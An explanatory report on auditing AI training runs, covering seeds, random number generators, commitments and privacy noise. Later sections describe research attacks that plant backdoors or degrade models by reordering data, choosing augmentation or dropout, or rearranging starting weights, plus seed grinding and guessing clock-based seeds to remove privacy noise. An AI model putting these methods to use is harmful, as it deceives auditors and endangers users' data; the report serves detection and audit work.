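# Verifying the Data and Randomness Used in AI Training

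## What an auditor has to check in a training run

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers called weights. A program adjusts the weights step by step until the model does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. The final weights depend on the data, the code, and the random numbers that set the starting weights, the order of the data and any noise added during training.

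The organisation that trains a model (the developer) usually makes claims about the training, for example that it left out private medical records or the questions of a safety test the model later took. An auditor is an independent party who checks such claims for a regulator, a customer or perhaps another government. The auditor can learn little about them from the finished weights. Aguirre and Millet (2024) noted in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that an auditor could not even be sure that a set of weights came from a given set of inputs, because running the same code on the same data twice can produce different weights. Even if a developer published everything it claimed to have used, nobody could tell whether it had used something else.

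### From raw text to finished model

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) documents a current run in unusual detail. Its largest model has about 375 billion weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a far smaller model, with 1.6 billion weights, which the company Gensyn trained so that anyone can repeat any step.

The developer first gathers web pages, code, scientific papers and similar material, removes what is poor, and mixes the rest in chosen proportions. Much of the data may be synthetic, meaning that other programs generated it, as with about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of the K2-Horizon corpus. This stage already involves randomness. A language model that writes synthetic text picks each token at random from a weighted list, and a developer who sets documents aside for later testing normally picks those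 at random too.

The program then fills the model with random starting weights, because weights that start out identical receive identical corrections and never become different. OPEN-1B's starting weights came from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations. Setting them took more than a billion random draws before training began.

More random draws set the order in which a model reads its training data. For OPEN-1B, one random sequence determined which source (web, code or mathematics) supplied the next document, another fixed the order of the files within each source, and a third shuffled the documents within each file. The program then joined the documents into one stream, cut it into windows of 4,096 tokens and grouped the windows into batches.

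The program then trains the model in gradient steps. For each batch, it measures how badly the model predicts the text, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error (the gradient), and makes those changes. K2-Horizon's largest model went through 450,000 such steps of about 34 million tokens each, 15.1 trillion tokens in all. A plain gradient step uses no random numbers, but two runs of the same step can still give different results. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order in which the chip adds its terms, and different chips add in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues therefore separate determinism, the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, the same result to the last bit on any machine. An auditor with its own hardware needs reproducibility. Timing can also make runs differ. *Optimizing High-Throughput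 Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which identical configurations read their batches in different orders because of race conditions between parallel loading processes.

Some methods add new randomness within every training step. Dropout switches off a random selection of the model's internal signals so that the model does not rely on only a few of them. Augmentation randomly alters the examples, for instance by cropping or flipping a picture. Privacy-protecting training adds random noise to the gradients to hide any one person's record. Not every run uses these methods, and OPEN-1B had no dropout.

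The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. Saving one requires no randomness, but it lets people choose where to resume training. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and resumed from a saved copy when the error suddenly spiked. Forty times it went back further than the latest checkpoint, once by 4,217 steps. Near step 199,500, the same spike kept recurring in replays until the team restarted from step 196,000. The team also changed the data mix after 210,000 steps. The released model therefore comes from one of many branches of training, and a truthful account of the run has to include the abandoned branches. To save space, the team kept only some checkpoints long term, usually one every 5,000 steps.

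After this main phase (pre-training), the K2 Team averaged the last few checkpoints, trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, and then made five specialist versions by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model acts (for example, by using a search engine), a checker scores the outcome, and the program adjusts the weights to favour what succeeded. The team merged the five versions and finished with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of demonstrations). Fine-tuning, like pre-training, needs a random data order. Reinforcement learning depends on chance much more, because the model's own randomly sampled actions become its training data, so no list of that data exists beforehand. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives this as the reason its auditing method does not cover reinforcement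 learning.

### What a seed fixes

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), a survey of randomness in machine-learning software, explains that physical sources of chance, such as thermal noise, are too slow for training. Training programs instead make almost all of these draws with a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

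Take eight training examples, numbered 1 to 8, and a toy generator that remembers one number between 0 and 15. For its next output it multiplies that number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Seed 7 gives 6 (since 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves 6), then 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15. Hand these out in turn, so that example 1 holds 6, example 2 holds 1 and so on, and line the examples up from the smallest number to the largest. The reading order is

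2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 4, 7, 8.

Anyone who knows the rule and the seed will get this order, now or in ten years. Seed 8 gives 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and 0, and therefore the order

8, 3, 7, 2, 1, 4, 6, 5.

Both orders look equally random. But suppose the developer would benefit from having example 8 come first. Exactly one of the sixteen possible seeds does that, and it can be found by hand in a few minutes. Trying many seeds and keeping the one that gives the preferred result is called seed grinding, and it can't be detected from the shuffle alone.

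Another weakness of the toy generator is that anyone who sees one output can compute all the later ones. A cryptographically secure PRNG (CSPRNG) is one whose output no feasible computation can distinguish from true randomness without the seed. This prevents outsiders from predicting the draws, but whoever picks the seed can still compute them.

A seed also controls only the random operations that the programmer has connected to it. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which the seed set the initial weights and the dropout but not the shuffle, so runs with three different seeds all read the data in the same order. A reported seed may therefore not determine all the randomness in a run.

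At least in models of a billion weights, the choice of pre-training seed affects safety-relevant behaviour, and knowing the seed is not enough to recover the model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took models of this size that other researchers had pre-trained on 25 data collections, with three seeds for each. They gave every model the same safety training and then tested it on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get round a refusal. Two models built on the same pre-training run gave way to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pre-training seed differed, and to 0.779 when the data differed as well, although how often a model gave way did depend strongly on the data. When the team repeated one run from its own seed, the correlation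 was 0.844, much closer to the figure for a different seed than to that for a shared run.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and backdoors

An audit needs ways to hold people to what they said earlier. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and finding two files with the same hash is infeasible. A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that binds its author to something revealed later. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a commitment must reveal nothing about the content, and its author must not be able to match it to different content later. A bare hash of guessable content isn't secret, since anyone can hash a guess and compare, so practical schemes mix in a secret random value. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular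 private key approved that exact file, but not that its contents are true.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or algorithm that only the holder of a secret can trigger or exploit. Inspecting the finished model can't replace auditing its training, because theorists have constructed backdoors that no feasible inspection of the weights can detect, provided a certain mathematical problem is as hard as they conjecture. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes this result.

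### Three claims that need separate evidence

What the developer says about a run can be broken into three claims:

- Data: the developer trained on this data and no other.
- Draws: nobody chose the random draws to suit a purpose.
- Computation: the developer ran the stated computation on that data with those draws.

An auditor has to check the data, the random draws and the arithmetic separately, because even conclusive proof of one doesn't establish the others. In the run on eight examples, even if the developer committed to the file of examples in advance and the auditor has proved that the program read nothing else, the developer may still have tried different seeds until seed 8 put example 8 first. If the seed came from a public lottery, the program may still have skipped the update for example 3. If the auditor repeats every step from the stated starting weights and reproduces the released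 model to the last digit, the arithmetic is correct. But the "random" starting weights may have come from an earlier, undisclosed run on a ninth example, which would make the claims about the data and the draws both false.

Choi and colleagues point to the extreme form of this trick, a transcript that declares the finished weights to be the initial ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the dishonest training procedure differs from the honest one only in how it generates the randomness for the model's first layer.

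The data claim is the hardest of the three to check because it includes the words "and no other." In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) distinguish developers who use undeclared data, such as questions from a later test, from developers who falsely claim to have withheld a particular sample. Choi and colleagues add developers who claim to have used more data than they did, and concede that any audit requiring much less computation than the training itself will almost certainly miss a difference of a few data points. This matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

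The claims also have to hold at every stage, and an auditor has to check that the filtered data is the data used in training and that the trained model is the one the public uses. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that cryptographers had proofs for separate stages but nobody had yet linked them from end to end.

### Who might tamper

The developer is the most obvious party to suspect. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) models the developer as one that may gain by breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still look compliant. Liu and Sharma go further and assume a malicious developer with full control of the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage.

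But an honest developer may also pass on a falsehood unknowingly. An employee working against the developer may need to change only a seed in a settings file. Even a routine decision could hide tampering. At the K2 Team, an engineer decided how far to rewind when a spike kept returning, and such a decision looks the same whatever the motive. The developer's suppliers may also introduce false data. Gensyn took OPEN-1B's data from four public collections, added three light filters, and otherwise relied on the publishers' cleaning. Outside software carries a similar risk. Prabhu and colleagues describe how an attacker who compromises one library can steer the random numbers of every program built on it. Official standards can be flawed too. The design of Dual_EC_DRBG, a standardized random number generator, allowed for a secret key that would let its holder predict the output. Finally, an intruder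 may break in from outside, or may only need to predict the random draws from a carelessly chosen seed.

What counts as evidence depends on whether the auditor is concerned about an intruder or the developer. Signed logs kept by the developer are good evidence against an intruder but very weak evidence against the developer, who holds the signing key and can sign a false log as easily as a true one.

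### What the auditor gets to see

| The auditor receives | Data | Draws | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only | Statistical hints | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Records as well | Can inspect what the developer declared | Can read the stated seed | Can look for inconsistencies |
| The full training transcript | Can replay parts and look for extra data | Can recompute the draws, but not learn why the developer used this seed | Can replay parts and compare weights |

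An auditor can learn something about a training run from the model alone. Chang and colleagues matched models to their pre-training runs purely by which jailbreak prompts worked on them. They picked the right run out of 75 every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. However, the same method identified the right data collection in only 24 of 50 cases, and it needs reference models for comparison. *OVIG* (2026) states more generally that tests on the finished model help establish ownership or the use of particular data, but do not by themselves show that the developer followed the declared process.

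Records are documents about the run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a family of open models, provides extensive records, with a public list of all training datasets, their versions and licences, and a checkpoint for each stage after pre-training. A training transcript is more detailed and contains the data, its order, the settings, the seeds and the checkpoints that the developer says produced the model. An auditor can use it to re-run parts of the training, though Choi and colleagues estimate that a government that re-ran everything would have to spend as much on computing as all developers combined. The transcript also exposes the developer's trade secrets, so Choi and colleagues' method assumes that the developer trusts the auditor with them.

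### A seed that is known and yet beyond anyone's control

Anyone can replay OPEN-1B because all its random draws follow from one published seed, 42. Without the seed, a replay would diverge at the first draw. But a seed is a weakness if someone knows it too early or can pick it freely. A data supplier who knew the seed and the code in advance could in principle work out where in the shuffle a planted document would land. Programmers often use 42 out of habit, so a deliberate search for a favorable seed is unlikely, but a replay cannot rule one out. Prabhu and colleagues see the same trade-off in JAX, a programming framework that makes users supply every seed. This helps users repeat their results but leaves them solely responsible for the seed's security.

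Much of the conflict is a matter of timing. No one should be able to predict or control the starting weights and the shuffle until the developer has fixed the data and the code, but after that the seed can be public. The seed for privacy noise, however, has to stay secret for as long as the people in the data need protection, because anyone who learns it can subtract the noise. Only an auditor whom the developer already trusts with that data can safely receive that seed.

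## How machine-learning software produces random numbers

Machine-learning software produces the starting weights, shuffles and privacy noise of a training run in much the same way. The operating system or the programmer supplies a seed, and a generator expands it into a stream of whole numbers. Further arithmetic turns these into the values the program needs, very often Gaussian numbers, which are draws from the bell curve. To recompute one draw, an auditor has to repeat every step exactly.

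### One Gaussian number, from seed to weight

A seed that nobody can guess has to come from a physical source. As Prabhu and colleagues describe, Unix-like operating systems gather thermal noise, fan noise and the timing of keystrokes and mouse movements into an entropy pool, which they use to seed a CSPRNG. Programs read the CSPRNG's output from a special file, /dev/urandom. Windows similarly uses the timing of interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work.

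If a program has to give the same result every time, the programmer chooses its seed. For example, the programmer might choose 0 as the seed for the Mersenne Twister, the generator that NumPy (Python's standard numerical library) still uses in its older functions.

The Mersenne Twister's state consists of 624 integers of 32 bits each, numbered from 0. Entry 0 is the seed, which is 0 in this example. To compute each later entry, the generator XORs the top two bits of the previous entry into its bottom two, multiplies the result by 1,812,433,253, adds the new entry's number, and keeps the last 32 bits. The XOR has no effect when the previous entry is below 2^30, so entry 1 is 1 and entry 2 is 1,812,433,255. The entries after that look random. The generator then mixes the whole block and outputs 32-bit integers one at a time, starting with 2,357,136,044 and 2,546,248,239.

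Next the program produces a uniform number, one equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. NumPy's older functions take the top 27 bits of the first integer and the top 26 of the second, join them into one 53-bit integer and divide by 2⁵³. The result is 0.5488135, and the next two integers give 0.7151894. JAX's guide *Pseudorandom numbers*, which compares JAX with NumPy, includes both values.

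To pick at random from a set of choices, as in a shuffle, the program can instead divide a random integer by the number of choices and keep the remainder. This can make some choices more likely than others. With 32-bit integers and three billion documents, about 1.3 billion of the documents would come up twice as often as the rest. Careful software uses longer integers or discards the surplus values.

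The Box–Muller method turns two uniform numbers, u₀ and u₁, into two independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

z₀ = √(−2 ln u₀) × cos(2πu₁)

z₁ = √(−2 ln u₀) × sin(2πu₁)

The formulas treat z₀ and z₁, the two Gaussian numbers, as the coordinates of a point on a plane. The value u₁ sets the point's direction from the centre, with all directions equally likely, and u₀ sets its distance. Here the distance is √(−2 × −0.6000) = 1.0954, and the direction is 0.7151894 of a full turn, or 257.5 degrees. The cosine of that angle is −0.2170 and the sine is −0.9762. Multiplying each by the distance gives z₀ = −0.2377 and z₁ = −1.0693. To make a starting weight on the scale of OPEN-1B's, the program multiplies z₀ by 0.02 and gets −0.0048.

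NumPy itself gives a different answer for seed 0. Its older functions use a variant of Box–Muller that avoids the sine and cosine, and they turn the same two uniform numbers into 1.7641. Its newer functions use the Ziggurat method, which covers the bell curve with 256 horizontal strips of equal area. The program picks a strip and a position along it at random. The point almost always lies safely under the curve, and its position is the answer. Near the edge, the program makes a slower check and may have to draw again. According to NumPy's *What's new or different*, the Ziggurat method is two to ten times faster than the old method but can't reproduce the old values.

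An auditor can learn little from "seed 0" without also knowing the generator, the conversion method and the software version. JAX's developers once warned users that a coming change to its generator would alter the numbers produced from a given seed, so people would no longer be able to reproduce things such as a model's initial weights.

### Why the newer generators work from a counter

The Mersenne Twister has to produce its numbers in order, which makes it poorly suited to thousands of processor cores drawing at once. The JAX guide shows how order affects the result with a function that draws two numbers and adds the first to twice the second. With seed 0, the result is 0.5488 + 2 × 0.7152 = 1.9792. If the software swapped the two draws to save time, the result would be 1.8128.

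Philox and ThreeFry are counter-based generators. They compute draw number n by scrambling n with a key made from the seed, without needing any earlier draws. Each core can therefore take its own range of counters, and an auditor can recompute the billionth draw directly. JAX makes the programmer pass the key to every random function. Using the same key twice gives the same number twice, so the programmer has to keep splitting keys into new ones. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) argue in *JAX-Privacy* that handling keys this way makes the flow of random noise visible and the code much easier to audit.

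PCG64, NumPy's current default, multiplies and adds in the same way as the toy generator in the previous section, but its memory is 128 bits long and it scrambles each output.

All four generators are fast and repeatable, which is enough for shuffles, dropout and starting weights. These draws need an even spread and no patterns that could distort training. Repeatability also helps programmers find bugs. A CSPRNG would be just as repeatable from a recorded seed, but slower.

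### What the libraries do when nobody sets a seed

Prabhu and colleagues surveyed the random number generation of 13 machine-learning and privacy libraries. Their findings for the general ones were as follows.

| Library | Default generator | Seed when the programmer gives none |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, on the main processor | Mersenne Twister | Operating system; on Windows, the clock |
| PyTorch, on a graphics chip | Philox | Operating system |
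| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None; the programmer must supply one |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system |
| scikit-learn | NumPy's | NumPy's |
| Keras | That of the framework underneath | The fixed string "global_seed" |
| TF.Keras | TensorFlow's | A random number from 1 to 1 billion |

In PyTorch, the same seed gives different numbers on the main processor and on a graphics chip, so a record of the run has to include where each draw took place.

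The survey's text limits PyTorch's clock seeding to 32-bit Windows, but PyTorch's *GeneratorImpl.cpp*, from version 2.6, uses the clock for CPU seeding on any Windows machine, because compilers for 64-bit Windows also set the flag it checks. The file includes a comment that the seeding code is "probably not the right thing to do".

The Keras entry looks wrong, or at least out of date. Keras' *SeedGenerator class* describes one shared internal seed generator for programs that give no seed. In *Negative seed values are being generated(integer overflow)*, the programmer daehyun99 stepped through the code and found that this generator starts from a random positive number. The string may only be the label under which Keras stores it.

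The more values a seed could have had, the harder it is to guess. PyTorch reads 64 bits from the operating system for the main processor and keeps 53 for a graphics chip. At a million guesses a second, trying every 64-bit seed would take more than 500,000 years, and trying every 53-bit seed would take about 285 years. TF.Keras has a billion possible seeds, which would take 17 minutes to try. JAX cuts an integer seed to 32 bits unless the programmer has switched on a 64-bit mode that hardly anyone uses (botev-openai, 2025, *Unsafe cast u32 -> i32 in threefry_seed*), so trying all of its seeds would take a little over an hour.

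The survey also found that almost none of the libraries test their output statistically. Most check only that the same seed gives the same numbers, or that the numbers match stored values or stay within bounds. JAX Privacy, an add-on to JAX, compares its Gaussian numbers with the bell curve. TensorFlow tests two other distributions, and only when a program uses it through Keras. PyTorch has a test for one module, which according to the survey no machine-learning function uses. The gap matters because a mistake in the conversion can be perfectly repeatable. A program that left out the 2 under the root in the Box–Muller formulas would make every number 29% too small and still pass a test for repeatability. (Prabhu and colleagues built a tool, RNGGuard, to run statistical tests during training.)

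### Why privacy noise needs a secure generator

Differential privacy guarantees that a training procedure's results would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing from the data. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any set of outcomes on one is at most e^ε times its probability on the other, plus δ. The small numbers ε and δ measure how much privacy can be lost.

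The usual method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, adds the gradients together and then adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum. The sample code in the *FAQ* for Opacus, a PyTorch library for private training, uses a maximum length of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.1. Multiplying the −0.2377 worked out above by 1.1 gives noise of −0.26. If the true sum for some weight is 0.40, the program uses 0.14. Anyone who can compute the −0.26 can subtract it from 0.14 to recover the 0.40, and an attacker can often reconstruct training examples from exact gradients.

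Keeping the seed secret does not guarantee that the noise is unpredictable, because a generator's output can reveal its inner state. Each output of the Mersenne Twister is a reversible scrambling of one of its 624 entries, so anyone who sees 624 outputs in a row can rebuild the whole state and compute everything that follows. In private training, an onlooker may see something close to those outputs. The theory allows for an adversary who sees every step, and where the true gradient is zero, as it can be for a word that doesn't occur in the batch, the noisy value is pure noise. Recovering the generator's integers from rounded Gaussian numbers is harder, but nothing in the Mersenne Twister's design prevents it. The state of Philox or ThreeFry can't be recovered so easily, but their designers gave up cryptographic strength for speed. Only a CSPRNG is designed to make it infeasible to compute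 the rest of the noise from part of it.

Even that doesn't quite meet the definition, which allows the adversary unlimited computing power. A contributor to the forum thread *Cryptographically Secure RNG in Opacus* notes that, strictly speaking, Opacus provides only "computational" differential privacy, but thinks the distinction has little practical use.

An attacker's easier option is to guess the seed. Prabhu and colleagues give an example from federated learning, in which many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train on their own data and send only their changes to a central server. The server combines the changes, adds noise and sends the result back. The survey found that in TensorFlow Federated, the server set the initial seed for this noise from its clock and increased it by a fixed amount each round.

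Suppose a server takes its seed from a clock that counts microseconds, and a malicious participant can tell to within ten seconds when the server started. The clock passes through 10 million values in that time, so the seed has only about 23 bits of uncertainty (log₂ of 10 million ≈ 23.3), even if it is 64 bits long. At a million guesses a second, the participant can try them all in ten seconds, offline, where the server can't detect the guesses.

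An attacker can easily tell when a guessed seed is right. Noise from a wrong seed has almost no correlation with the server's update, about 0.001 in a model with a million weights, while noise from the right seed matches the update closely unless the added noise was tiny. Because the seed changes predictably from round to round, one correct guess also reveals the noise in every later round. Prabhu and colleagues describe this attack and don't report testing it, but each step is simple.

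They call a CSPRNG a strict requirement for differential privacy, yet found only two privacy libraries that offered one. IBM's Diffprivlib can take its randomness directly from the operating system. The other, Opacus, has a secure mode that is off by default because it slows training a great deal. Opacus's developers advise users to experiment without the mode, then train the final model from scratch with it on. The secure mode also depended on a companion library whose last update was in 2021 and which needed manual repair to work with current versions. In FedML-AI, a federated-learning platform, users could not change the generator without editing the source code.

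JAX Privacy had no secure option in the survey, but its *Examples Guide* now describes an example program with cryptographically secure noise. The program does not change the library's default. Speed may be less of an obstacle than it used to be. In a test on a toy model, debanganghosh08, who wrote the program's first version, had the main processor prepare the secure noise while the accelerator computed gradients. Each step took 0.030 seconds, against 0.039 with JAX's ordinary generator. But McKenna and colleagues, who developed JAX Privacy, report that it has also been used to pre-train VaultGemma, a private language model with a billion weights. A model of that size needs about a billion fresh Gaussian numbers at every step.

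The choice of batches also affects privacy. If each example has only a small random chance of entering a given batch, an onlooker can't tell whether it took part, so the developer can claim the same privacy guarantee with less noise. The forum contributor points out that forming the batches with an insecure generator removes this benefit but not the basic guarantee.

The privacy guarantee also depends on how the program draws the batches. The standard analysis assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example is randomly included in or left out of each batch, independently of the others. Most training programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size, and McKenna and colleagues warn that this invalidates the stated guarantee. Several of JAX Privacy's example programs do this, and the guide labels them as demonstrations only. The mistake is hard to notice during training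 because a model with too little privacy protection trains smoothly and often scores better than it should.

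## Altering a model through data order, initial weights and dropout

Someone who controls the random draws of a training run can change the resulting model without adding an example or changing a label. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers showed this for data order, augmentation, initial weights and dropout. They used small models, nearly all of them image classifiers, so their results are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in a language model with billions of weights.

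### Why order changes the weights

Each gradient step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A model with a single weight w might predict w × x, with its error measured as half the squared difference between that prediction and the right answer y. The gradient is (wx − y) × x. Example A has x = 1 and y = 2, and example B has x = 2 and y = 2. The weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1, so each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weight.

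If the model trains on A first, the gradient is −2 and w becomes 0.2. B's gradient is then (0.4 − 2) × 2 = −3.2, and w ends at 0.52. If it trains on B first, the gradient is −4 and w becomes 0.4. A's gradient is then −1.6, and w ends at 0.56.

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, gives the general rule. After a step on batch A, the gradient for batch B is approximately

∇L_B(θ) − η H_B ∇L_A(θ).

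θ stands for the weights before either step, η for the learning rate, and ∇L_B(θ) for the gradient B would have if it came first. H_B is B's curvature, meaning how fast B's gradient changes as the weights move. In the example, B's gradient is 4w − 4, so its curvature is 4. The correction is −0.1 × 4 × (−2) = 0.8, which changes B's gradient from −4 to −3.2.

The program multiplies this correction by the learning rate again when it updates the weights, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the two orders would end up only 0.0004 apart. But every pair of batches in an epoch (one full pass through the data) produces a similar term. In a random order these terms point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. If someone picks an order in which the terms point in similar directions, the sum grows with the number of steps, which makes it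 a hundred times larger over 10,000 steps.

### Reordering the data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, exploited this by ordering genuine, correctly labelled examples according to how badly a model did on them. The attacker didn't need access to the model being trained, because a smaller substitute model trained on the same data ranked the examples well enough.

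One target was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After honest training it classified 90.5% of unseen test pictures correctly. When the attacker changed only the order of the batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker also moved pictures between batches, the model's best accuracy, around 30%, came in the first epoch, while the attacker was only observing. In almost every later epoch it did no better than guessing. In another test, a single badly ordered epoch, the tenth, left accuracy three points lower at the hundredth. A small text model that sorted news articles by topic was harder to harm. Reordering its batches changed accuracy by less than a point, although moving articles between batches lowered it by 2 to 34 points.

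The team also planted a backdoor in VGG16, another image network, using only unmarked pictures. They chose pictures that together pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as marked ones would have. The model then gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of pictures bearing a flag-like pattern, compared with 11% after honest training. The result varied a lot with the chosen label (±13 points), and a different pattern, made of nine white lines, worked only 34% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 78.5%, against 79.6% after honest training, a gap smaller than the honest baseline's variation of ±1.5 points.

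An auditor with a list of everything used in training could detect this backdoor by counting how often each picture appears, because the method repeats some pictures and leaves out others. Plain reordering can be detected by recomputing the shuffle from the stated seed, but not by counting, since every picture still appears once per epoch. Neither check is enough if the tampering happens in the disk or the storage software, both of which Shumailov and colleagues list as possible places for it. The training program's log would then show the order it requested rather than the order it received. The auditor would have to repeat some training steps with the logged order and find that the resulting weights differ.

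### Choosing the augmentation

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson falsified a model's robustness certificate by altering its random noise. They knew of only two earlier attacks through randomness. One was the reordering described above, and the other used data augmentation, whose code programmers often take from outside libraries without reading it.

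*Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes three malicious augmentation routines. One rotated some pictures by 45 degrees and changed their labels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model put every rotated picture in the attacker's class but scored 94.7% on ordinary pictures, compared with 94.4% after honest training. Comparing the labels before and after augmentation would reveal the change. Another routine kept the labels but used a picture-generating network that sometimes drew the wrong content, which a reviewer could detect by looking at the pictures but not by reading the code.

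Only the third routine left both pictures and labels legitimate. It used AugMix, an established method that blends several randomly altered versions of a picture, but the attacker chose the blending settings that should have been random. Unmodified AugMix could have produced any of the resulting pictures. Rance and colleagues report that this worked significantly better on CIFAR-10 than the ordering backdoor. An auditor could detect the attack by recomputing the settings from the seed. The code would also look odd, because the routine has to store earlier pictures and train its own stand-in model.

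### Rearranging the starting weights

Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, rearranged honestly drawn starting weights without changing their values, so the average and spread stayed the same. Their networks used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. The rearrangement grouped the negative weights so that many units output zero, and training doesn't adjust a unit's weights while it outputs zero. The full rearrangement stops learning altogether, so the team used a weaker version that would let a user still see some progress.

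Accuracy fell from above 98% to 50% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from above 90% to just over 50% on Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and from 65% to 50% on CIFAR pictures. The method works with any training data.

Statistics on the weight values can't detect this tampering, but unlike the theorists' undetectable backdoors, it can be detected from the positions of the large and small weights. Seed grinding can't produce such an arrangement. By Grosse and colleagues' formula, the chance that a layer of only 100 weights has its smaller half in the upper rows is about 1 in 10²⁹, and there are fewer than 2 × 10¹⁹ 64-bit seeds. If an auditor recomputes the starting weights from the seed, they will not match the tampered ones.

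An auditor may be able to learn something about the starting weights from the finished model. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, favour certain tokens even before training, and the seed determines which. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), Li, Tong and colleagues found that a model with 1.2 billion weights preferred token 23,062 with seed 42 and token 20,694 with seed 43. The bias survives training, and their method, SeedPrint, uses it to distinguish models that differ only in their starting weights. They designed it to identify models, so a developer who hides the starting weights would be a harder test. Generated text alone is a weaker clue, because such models become harder to tell apart by their writing as training goes on, according to *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025).

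### Choosing what dropout switches off

In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) let an attacker choose which internal signals dropout switched off, but not how many. The training data and all the arithmetic remained correct.

Always switching off the strongest signals nearly stopped the models from learning. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.1% on MNIST, from 82.8% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.9% to 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The effect faded when dropout switched off 10% of the signals instead of half. Anyone would notice such a failure, but they might blame a bug.

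A subtler version targeted one class, apples in CIFAR-100. The attacker reserved a tenth of the units in one layer and trained them almost only on a few pictures of apples. The trained model found 98% of the apples, up from 80.2% with honest training, but only 47.1% of the pictures it labeled as apples were apples, down from 81.7%. Overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly above the honest average of 60.9%. The test set has 10,000 pictures, including 100 of apples, so the model mistook about 110 other pictures for apples instead of about 18, too few to change overall accuracy much. The figures for honest training are averages over five runs, while those for the attack come from the best run, which the team justifies by noting that an attacker can also pick the best.

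Accuracy figures for each class would expose the apple attack. Yuan and colleagues think recording every dropped signal would add too much overhead, and they point out that an accused party could always blame chance. Both problems are smaller if a recorded seed determines which signals are dropped, because an auditor can then regenerate the one correct set of choices for a few steps.

### Evidence from language models

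Nobody appears to have published an attack that alters a full-size language model only by reordering its training data, although *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who work together, cites a 2026 paper on backdoors made by ordering clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes backdoors made by adding poisoned documents to the pre-training data instead.

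LeDoux's own experiment comes closest. It trained a two-layer transformer to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 9,973, using 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible sums. With a fresh shuffle every epoch, the model got 0.30% of the test sums right after 5,000 epochs. With each of two orders that stayed the same in every epoch, one of them a random shuffle, it reached 99.5%, after 487 and 659 epochs. With the examples sorted by their answers, the model did not learn.

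The effect was much smaller when data was plentiful. With division by 97 and about a quarter of all possible sums in the training set, the fixed orders sped up learning by roughly 20% in a test with one seed. A language model that reads most of its data only once also has no repeated order to exploit. Dropout attacks can't affect models without dropout, such as OPEN-1B. Many language models use smoother units than ReLU, so Grosse and colleagues' rearrangement may not work on them.

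### Telling tampering from an ordinary seed

An auditor who cannot recompute the random draws can only check whether the model looks unusual for an honest run. Overall scores of language models often vary little between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Only two of the fifty runs had unusual accuracy, and in both the error had spiked during training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tests.

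Results are not always this stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences on several benchmarks between models of 1.3 billion weights, even when only the starting weights changed. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores varied between seeds by about twice the ±3.4 points expected from the test's size. Models with similar total scores also give different answers. Agreement between van der Wal and colleagues' models was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers.

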